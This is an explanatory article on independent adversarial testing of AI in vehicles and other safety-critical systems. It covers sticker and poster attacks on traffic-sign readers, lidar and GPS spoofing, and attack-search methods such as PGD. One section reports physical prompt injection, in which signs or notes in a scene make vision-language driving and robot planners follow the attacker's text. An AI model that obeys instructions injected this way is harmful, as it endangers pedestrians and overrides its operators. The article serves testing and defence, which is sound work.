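# Independent adversarial testing of AI in transport and other safety-critical systems

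## What are adversarial inputs, and what is an independent robustness test?

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed or altered to make an AI system err. In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern that resembles graffiti (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). A person still reads the sign as "STOP", but the team's image classifier, a neural network they had trained to sort pictures of US road signs into 17 types, labelled it "Speed Limit 45".

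They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave the wrong label they intended every time. Then they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier labelled 84.8% of the sampled video frames "Speed Limit 45". It had labelled every sampled frame of a clean stop sign correctly, so the stickers caused the errors.

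The experiment was easier than an attack on a real car. The team knew the inner workings of the classifier, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures at random instead, the share classified as they intended fell to about 70%. A production vehicle also has to find the sign in the scene and combine information from many frames, so these rates do not apply to whole vehicles.

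Still, the experiment shows a kind of failure that a developer can easily miss, so some people want an outside party to look for it before a system goes into service. In an independent robustness test, an organisation that neither developed nor bought the system tries to make it fail with adversarial inputs, under stated limits on what the attacker can do, and reports how often the attacks succeed.

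### Average error and worst-case error

The classifier in the stop-sign experiment labelled 91% of its ordinary test images correctly. Eykholt and colleagues trained a second one, mostly on German signs, that correctly labelled 95.7% of its test set and 99.4% of 181 photographs of stop signs taken by the team. Despite this accuracy, it classified a stop sign bearing stickers designed for this model as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

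Both sets of numbers are right, because they measure different things. An ordinary test estimates the average error over typical inputs:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture of a sign, and *y* is its correct label. *D* is the distribution of inputs the system receives in normal use, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The model is *f*, and θ stands for its internal parameters, which are set during training. *L* is the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest version, *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the whole expression is the error rate.

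An attacker does not draw inputs from *D*. The attacker takes an input and searches for the alteration that does the most damage:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The new symbol *x′* stands for an altered version of *x*. The expression under "max" limits the alteration. In it, ‖*x′* − *x*‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the most that the attacker may change any pixel. The maximum selects the worst alteration within that limit. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, say that developers minimise this quantity in adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacked examples. Without the maximum, this quantity is the ordinary average.

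Suppose a model misreads 9 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and for each of another 700, some permitted alteration would make it fail. Its average error is 0.9% and its worst-case error is 70.9%. The worst-case error can be much higher than the average error but never lower, because the attacker can always leave a photograph unaltered.

More ordinary testing does little to close this gap. If one in a billion possible changes to an image fools the model, a tester who tries a million at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which changes increase its error and find a failure almost directly. A developer can therefore log many uneventful test miles and learn almost nothing about the worst case.

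The worst case also depends on which alterations are permitted. The limit in the formula suits faint changes spread over a whole digital image. A small ε would rule out a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest alone. The attacker in the formula also picks a new alteration for every picture, whereas one sticker has to work from every distance and angle. For the same set of permitted alterations, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the error that any one sticker could cause. A tester who reports a worst-case error has to state a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because the figure is almost meaningless without one. A claim of adversarial robustness holds only for inputs of the stated kind.

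That statement should also include the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45", while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. The success rate of untargeted attacks is usually more relevant to safety, because mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is also dangerous.

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Car industry engineers deal with three kinds of failure, each covered by its own standard. Any of these failures could cause a vehicle to run a stop sign.

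The camera might break, or a software bug might discard its picture. Functional safety and ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cover such failures. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

The system might also work as designed and still not be good enough, for instance when low sun washes out the sign. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this case. The causes it lists include a system's inability to perceive its environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it notes that these matter especially for machine learning. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, so an engineer could follow it fully without checking whether the sign reader copes with glare.

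Finally, someone might attack the vehicle. *Road Vehicles* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces.

The stickered stop sign does not fit neatly under either of the last two. It involves an attacker, which points to cybersecurity, but the attacker has not broken into anything. The camera captures the street accurately, the software runs as written, and the only thing altered is a public sign outside the vehicle. The weakness is in how well the model reads signs, which points to ISO 21448. That standard covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure such as signs, as well as misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. However, ISO excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from foreseeable misuse and assigns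 attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Whether a sticker on a sign alters the *system's* operation is debatable. In practice, the risk is that the safety team and the security team each assume the other is handling the problem.

The two disciplines also judge likelihood differently. A safety engineer asks how often a situation comes up, while a security engineer asks how hard an attack is. Frequency is a suitable measure for glare, but an attacker picks the time and place and can repeat whatever worked. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied both methods to the camera perception of a highly automated car. In the safety analysis, they gave adversarial misclassification the worst rating for controllability, because at the higher levels of automation no driver stands ready to take over. In the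 security analysis, they considered a sticker that makes another vehicle look like empty road. They rated its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and its overall risk as high. These ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data. Their more general conclusion, that weaknesses in neural networks lead to failures that neither analysis fully covers alone, seems sound.

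Most researchers treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem. Yan and Yin argue that they also belong in ISO 21448 work, partly because some artificial perturbations can stand in for bad weather or a failing sensor. On their view, adversarial tests have some value even if nobody attacks the vehicle. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), directly addresses the safety of AI in vehicles. Its scope statement lists insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as the sources of risk, but does not mention attackers.

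### Where input manipulation sits among other attacks

Altering what a model sees is only one way to attack it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. It calls input manipulation "evasion". The table below gives the main attacks on predictive AI, which includes sign readers and object detectors, with examples for a sign reader.

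| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Control over what the system sees | Stickers on a stop sign |
| Data poisoning | Training | Control over part of the training data | Mislabelled pictures in a public collection of sign images |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Control over training data and over later inputs | A model that reads signs correctly unless a small yellow square is present |
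| Model poisoning | Training or supply | Control over the model's parameters | A supplier delivers a pre-trained model that someone has tampered with |
| Energy-latency attack | After deployment | The ability to submit inputs | Inputs that slow the model until its answer comes too late |
| Model extraction | After deployment | The ability to submit inputs | An attacker builds a copy of the model to practise on |

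Vassilev and colleagues put generative AI, such as chatbots, in a separate branch of their taxonomy, where they add attacks through prompts. They leave out ordinary inaccuracy and conventional cyberattacks, such as those on the computers that run a model.

The kind of robustness test described above tests for evasion. It is a poor way to find a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the tester may never try that trigger. An agency worried about poisoned training data would need to ask for other evidence, such as where the data and the pre-trained parts came from.

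The result of a test depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In white-box testing the tester has access to the model's internal workings, while in black-box testing the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Black-box attacks are closer to what most real attackers could do, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to find out how a system holds up against the strongest opponent. The distinction is also blurred, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, develop the attack on that, and then use it on the real target, often successfully. Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box set-up on similar grounds, arguing that someone who owns the car could reverse-engineer a close approximation of its model.

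### Who tests, and for whom

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own product. In second-party testing, the buyer tests it, as when a transit agency tries out a driverless shuttle before paying for it. In third-party testing, the tester is independent of both developer and buyer. Real projects can blur these categories. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues developed audit requirements and tried them on a traffic-sign recogniser. The team came from the car-parts supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and a TÜV company, one of the German testing and certification firms. Such cooperation may well produce better test methods, but it isn't third-party testing in the sense used here, because the developer's staff helped to run the test.

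What an agency can do with a test result depends on the legal regime. Under type approval, which the European Union uses for cars, an authority must approve a type of product before anyone may sell it. The authority often relies on a technical service, an organisation it designates to test or audit on its behalf. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the authority can investigate and order recalls afterwards. An official in a type-approval system can therefore ask for an adversarial test report and withhold approval without one. To require testing before deployment under self-certification, regulators would have to add an approval step or attach the requirement to another decision, such as an operating permit or a public purchase.

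Test results often become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases usually consist of claims, arguments and evidence, which Stroud (2026) also discusses in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*. For example, "the vehicle stops at stop signs" would be a claim. A low attack success rate under a stated threat model would be one piece of evidence for it, and the argument would need to include reasons why that threat model is the right one for the streets where the vehicle will drive.

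An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its "stated use" includes its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes Level 4 vehicles on the SAE scale as those that drive themselves without human intervention under certain conditions, such as on a given type of road. Level 5 vehicles would do so everywhere. Developers can handle many ordinary weaknesses by narrowing the domain, for instance by keeping the vehicle off the road in snow. This works much less well against adversarial inputs. A vehicle can detect snow and pull over, but it cannot reliably check that no signs have been maliciously altered, because the attack makes the altered sign look like something else.

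The case for outside testing is strongest for mission-critical systems, meaning those whose failure can directly kill or injure people or stop an essential service. These include automated driving systems, driver-assistance functions that brake or steer, and AI that reads signals for a train, but not a chatbot that answers questions about bus fares. Some systems are harder to classify. A model that decides which stretches of railway track an inspector should visit first can contribute to a derailment, but only if the inspectors and the other checks on the line also fail, so it doesn't meet the definition. It would meet the definition if the railway dropped those other checks and relied on the model alone.

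## How well do adversarial attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers often report that their attacks on traffic-sign recognition systems succeed more than half the time, but they usually test models that they run themselves. In the few tests on cars sold to the public, attacks that hide a real sign have mostly failed, while a recent attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there worked almost every time.

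### From altered signs to production cars

The 2017 sticker attack fooled a classifier that saw only cropped pictures of signs. In 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt and colleagues, extended the method to detectors, which have to find signs in a whole scene. This gives an attacker two new options. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign prevent the system from detecting it. In an appearing attack, another object, such as a poster, makes the system report a sign.

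In September 2017 *Fortune* published the headline "Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars", although the researchers had not tested a self-driving car. Tests on production cars came years later and were small. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide or fake traffic signs in the physical world. Only two included a production car. Jia and colleagues (2022) tested an unidentified car model, and Sato and colleagues (2024) tested one Tesla model. Both teams ran each attack only once.

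### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the cars are four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed-limit signs, and one could read both, so there were five functions to attack.

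Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks, on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They rebuilt three published methods, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022), because none of the three teams had released its code. The manufacturers keep their models secret, so Wang and colleagues designed the stickers against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tried them on the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

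The team put up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove past them at 5 mph, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign when passing it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models that the attacker had not seen.

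The best attack on each function probably matters more to a public agency than the average, because an attacker can buy the same model of car, try all six patterns in private and use whichever one works. One of the five functions had a reliable attack against it, and none of the methods tested was reliable against the other four. One of the two successful patterns came from the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had worked on unseen models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so a low published success rate is evidently little reassurance about a particular car.

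Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in US cars in 2023. This estimate seems high, because they count all sales by five brands although they tested four cars, and assume that every model of a brand reads signs as the tested one did. Three runs in good weather are also weak evidence of any one combination's success rate.

The tests could also have made the attacks look stronger than they would be on the street, because the signs were temporary and so would not have been on any map. On a public road, a good map might show a stop sign that the car's camera missed. However, for 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, including all those tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system uses anything except the camera.

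### Why a sign is easier to fake than to hide

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the attacks failed because of how the cars store what they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. These cars apparently store the sign with its location and delete it only after passing that location.

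Suppose a car has *m* separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *p*. If the moments are independent, the chances of hiding a real sign and of faking one are:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{m} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^{m}$$

A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign on only 35% of approaches (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each one fakes a sign on 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65).

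Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because the same sticker in the same light will tend to work, or fail, several times in a row. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the two attacks would succeed on 90% and 10% of approaches, the same as for a car with no memory. The true rates are probably between these and the rates under independence. On the car-park roof, each combination gave the same result in all three of its runs, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the pattern and the car than on chance.

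An attack is also more likely to hide a sign from a faster car, because the system has fewer moments in which to store it. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of moments as *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance over which the system can detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which it can store a sign. If *d* is 30 metres and *t* is one second, a car has about 13 moments at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would then hide the sign on 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The roof tests may therefore understate how well the same stickers would work in normal traffic.

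Wang and colleagues also applied this reasoning to the three hiding methods on public models, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table compares the usual measure, average success per video frame, with their estimate of how often the sign would stay hidden from a system with memory. The white-box columns show results for the model the attacker designed the pattern against, and the black-box columns show averages over six other models.

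| Hiding method | White-box, per frame | White-box, with memory | Black-box, per frame | Black-box, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The 2018 method shows how an average can mislead. It hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, and a car with memory needs only one such weak stretch to detect the sign. (Oddly, the method does better with memory on the other models than on its own. Presumably a few of the six models missed the sign at nearly every distance and raised the average.)

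Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, so the two can be compared fairly directly. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time on the model it was designed for and 64.2% on the other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. The hiding attack had seemed stronger when judged by single frames.

Still, memory can't be the whole explanation for why attacks failed on real cars. Only two of the four cars read stop signs. The one without memory displayed the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, while two of the attacks defeated the one with memory. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, although two cars are too few to conclude much. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor" and speculate that the vulnerable car may use an older model or one tuned to avoid false alarms.

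They also left out misreadings of one sign as another, the error that made the original sticker experiment famous. How memory affects that attack depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Their results therefore don't show whether any of these cars would read a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Newer attacks on signs and vehicles

If appearing attacks are easier, they should work better on production cars, and the best recent evidence supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like advertising or street art but that sign-recognition systems mistake for traffic signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front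 of the car or off to the side. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the team cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, appeared in 97% of runs.

The difference between 97% and 6.67% does not measure the effect of memory alone, since Ma and colleagues also used a newer method and different cars. In their outdoor tests with a separate camera, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of video frames overall. The false speed limit worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night, but even the lower rate is more than enough to fool a car that stores the first detection.

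Neither team measured what a production car would do after the mistake. A driver can ignore a wrong symbol on the dashboard, but the mistake is dangerous if it makes the car brake on a motorway. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in a simulator, where the vehicle stopped for the new poster, a fake stop sign, in all ten runs. It never stopped for three older fakes. The main reason seems to be that the software detected the new poster from much farther away, which left enough time for the detection to affect the driving.

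The researchers also asked 121 people about the images. Only 21% thought the new design showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought they might see the design in daily life. Most people would therefore find the poster a bit strange, but there are many strange posters beside roads and few people report them. An appearing attack also does not alter real signs, so a road crew inspecting signs for damage would miss it.

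Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, tried to make stickers on real signs less conspicuous by placing the pattern along the edge, which keeps the number or symbol clear. They report success rates of up to 90%, and checked printed samples from several distances and angles. They attacked sign classifiers rather than cars, so the same doubts apply as to the original sticker experiment. The study is better evidence that a person may overlook such an attack than that the attack would work on a vehicle.

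An attacker can also disguise a vehicle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a printed film with a camouflage pattern that disrupts object detectors. On a 1:18 scale model of a car, the film succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. Success was higher in simulation, which the paper attributes to simulated scenes that did not match the real ones closely enough. The scale-model results may not hold for a full-sized car in traffic.

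Even a reliable attack on a detector may not change how a vehicle drives. A complete driving system also tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls the vehicle, and any of these steps can compensate for a detection error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail did not affect how the full system drove. It also cites a case in which patches on the road surface made vehicles with automated lane centring leave their lane before a driver could have reacted. Testing the detector alone would not show which of these attacks was dangerous.

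### Lasers and mirrors against lidar

Many automated vehicles carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, partly as a safeguard against camera errors. Lidar is immune to the stickers that cause errors in camera-based models, but many lidar attacks corrupt the measurement itself, so even a perfect model would receive false data.

One such attack disrupts a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Automated vehicles can locate themselves to within centimetres by matching their lidar measurements against a detailed map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents an attack that overwrites some of these measurements by firing a laser at the sensor. In real-world experiments with ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three popular localisation methods tested. Such an error is larger than the width of a typical lane, so the vehicle could leave the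 road or look for a traffic light in the wrong place.

Earlier lidar spoofing attacks often failed in city streets and indoor spaces, where the sensor has many real features to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, raised the success rate in such places by changing the shape and timing of the false points. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar position with an estimate from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion and are unaffected by outside lasers. They report that this comparison detects the spoofing accurately and reduces the resulting position error.

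Attacking lidar with a mirror takes much less equipment and skill than using a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can redirect lidar beams so that the sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there or misses one that is. The paper includes controlled experiments with real mirrors and shows that the effect disrupts object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggers hazardous driving. Because the attack needs no electronics, a tester could not assume that only a well-funded attacker would try it.

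Whether a lidar attack ends in a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps from each attack to its possible consequences. In its analysis, an attack that removes an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if the system gives lidar priority over its other sensors, the attacker keeps up the interference almost continuously, and the vehicle is already close to the object. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the danger without fixing the lidar, for instance by having the vehicle slow down when its sensors disagree.

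### Written instructions in the scene

Some experimental vehicles and robots interpret a scene or plan their next action using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Designers hope that such models will cope with rare situations that ordinary training data do not cover. But the models also read any text in view and may treat it as an instruction. If they do, an attacker can give them instructions with an ordinary, readable sign, which security researchers call prompt injection.

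Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such signs on a driving model called DriveLM. In one scene, someone held up a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing the road, and the model correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but not its wording, the model chose to proceed. They therefore built a method that searches for the most effective combination of wording, colour, font, size and position. It succeeded up to 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, 95.5% on a system that tracks objects from a drone, and 72.8% on a simulated drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest success rate was at least 87%.

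The attacker in those experiments knew the system's task and standing instructions and could practise on the model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who does not know what the user has asked and cannot query the deployed system. In simulation, success rates ranged from 70% to 98% across ten models. On a camera-equipped ground vehicle, the success rate exceeded 80%, even with motion blur and changes in distance and lighting.

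Less polished attacks have succeeded less often. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 short printed notes placed on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. One note claimed to be a safety rule against using the blue basket. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note for comparison, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The models planned from photographs, and no robot moved. These figures are averages over fixed notes, whereas Burbano and colleagues report the best results of an automated search, so the two sets are hard to compare. All three models are older, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

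Samarakoon and colleagues found that simple defences helped a lot: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it check its plan in a separate step, or masking the text before the model saw the image. A sorting robot can usually ignore written notes, but a road vehicle can't ignore all text, because much of what it has to obey is written on signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with edited photographs of real streets. In one, an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement. In another, it was instructed to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. A useful defence has to separate legitimate text from the rest, and a tester would need to include both kinds, since a model that ignores every sign would pass a test made up only of malicious ones.

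For now, these models pose a limited risk to road traffic because they control so little. Ling and colleagues note that the models are still too slow for most safety-critical control, so vehicle developers use them mainly to describe or explain scenes. The risk will become much more serious if the models become fast enough to steer, and there is little sign that researchers are preparing for that. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that apply language models to urban mobility, many of them to traffic prediction and management. Only two included any security measures, and only one assessed vulnerabilities even partially.

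### Hostile use in the field

All the attackers so far have been researchers, but there is ample evidence of hostile interference with the satellite navigation signals that vehicles rely on. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no encryption or proof of origin, so an attacker can spoof them by transmitting a stronger false signal that makes a receiver calculate the wrong position. Jamming only blocks the signal, which a crew is more likely to notice.

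Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured GPS spoofing at sea. Large ships continuously broadcast their GPS positions, and the team analysed broadcasts made by more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for impossible movements, such as a ship that seemed to cross land, travel faster than 60 knots or jump more than 5 kilometres from its predicted course. They then identified places where this happened to many ships at once, because a broken receiver or a captain who falsifies a position affects only one ship. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

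In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same spoofing pattern at the same location in data from January 2025. They also detected persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. Monitoring could have warned crews about both places.

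Spoofing also threatens aircraft. In 2022, spoofing near Dallas confused air traffic controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 article from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Pilots had to switch to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration still lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it happens, partly for budget reasons, and can investigate only after someone reports an incident.

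States are responsible for some of the interference with satellite navigation. In October 2025 the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) condemned North Korea and Russia for recurring interference from their territory. The resolutions cover radio interference in general, so they don't show how much was spoofing. However, an ICAO working paper describes both jamming and spoofing by adversaries in conflict zones as harmful to air traffic worldwide.

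It is harder to say how often this happens in the air, because the available counts measure different things. Payload Asia (2025) reports airline-industry data showing that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, but a lost signal suggests jamming or a fault more than spoofing. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives an ICAO count of 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The one-month estimate is larger than the 21-month count, so the two groups must be counting in different ways.

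Satellite-navigation spoofing shows that some people will feed false inputs to vehicles on a large scale, even when lives are at risk. It is weaker evidence that people will use stickers or posters to fool a vehicle's AI, because GPS receivers aren't AI systems and spoofing them doesn't exploit a weakness in a neural network. Spoofing is also useful to an army, since one transmitter can mislead every ship or aircraft in a region. An altered stop sign affects a single junction, and only cars with vulnerable software. Vandals, extortionists or people with a grudge against driverless taxis seem more likely than a state to tamper with one.

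The public record is very different for adversarial patterns. In their review of the main physical attacks on sign readers, Wang and colleagues describe only researchers' experiments and mention no case in which someone used such a pattern to cause harm. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A stickered sign looks like ordinary vandalism, and if a car runs a stop sign because of the stickers, the cause looks like a faulty sign reader or an inattentive driver. To tell the difference, a crash investigator would have to photograph the sign before anyone cleaned it and run the car's own software on the images, which usually requires the manufacturer's help.

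## How is an adversarial robustness test carried out?

Suppose a city plans to run a driverless shuttle, and an independent tester must find out whether a printed pattern could keep it from detecting a stop sign. The tester first agrees on a threat model and a level of access to the system. A computer then searches for patterns that make the sign detector fail, and the tester prints the most effective ones and tests the whole shuttle against them. The search needs the most care, because a poor search makes a vulnerable system look robust.

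### Setting the terms

In the threat model for the shuttle, the attacker's goal could be to make it drive past the stop sign without stopping. The attacker might be allowed to use only stickers that cover at most a fifth of the sign and leave the word "STOP" legible.

These limits apply to the tester too. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count a successful attack that exceeds them, for example with a larger sticker, as useful research but not as a refutation of the developer's claim. The city should therefore examine the limits as closely as the result. If they cover only stickers on real signs, the shuttle could pass the test and still stop for a fake sign on a poster.

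Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole system works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A detector's parameters are a poor secret because every shuttle in the fleet probably carries the same copy, and replacing them means training and testing a new model.

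### Searching for damaging inputs

The tester can't try every possible pattern. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small input changes as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Instead, the tester picks a loss that rises as the detector's confidence score for the stop sign falls, and searches for the pattern that raises it the most.

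With white-box access, the tester can calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter. The standard way to use it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train more robust ones. It repeats a single step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

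Here *x<sup>t</sup>* is the picture after *t* steps and ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* is the gradient. The sign function keeps only its direction for each pixel, brighter or darker, and α is the size of the step. The projection Π<sub>ε</sub> moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. (Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs towards a higher loss.)

On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, common settings are a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If brightening a pixel keeps raising the loss, a pixel that starts at 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays there. All the other pixels change at the same time. For a sticker, the projection instead lets pixels under the sticker take any printable colour and keeps the rest unchanged.

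The search can get stuck at a pattern that is better than similar ones but far from the best, so testers restart it from random points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several pictures and reached very similar losses every time. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, but admit that an isolated input with a much higher loss could exist. A failed search is therefore evidence of robustness but, unlike a robustness certificate, does not prove it.

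### Making a pattern work outdoors

A pattern calculated for one digital picture often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem by raising the average loss over many viewing conditions. In simplified form, they look for the pattern that achieves

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x')),\,y\big)\Big]$$

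In this formula, *t* is one random combination of distance, angle, light and camera noise, and *T* is the range of combinations to cover. At each step, the computer draws a batch of simulated views, calculates the gradient for each, and changes the pattern in the direction that helps most on average. Details that fool the model from only one angle tend to cancel out, so the features that remain work from nearly everywhere.

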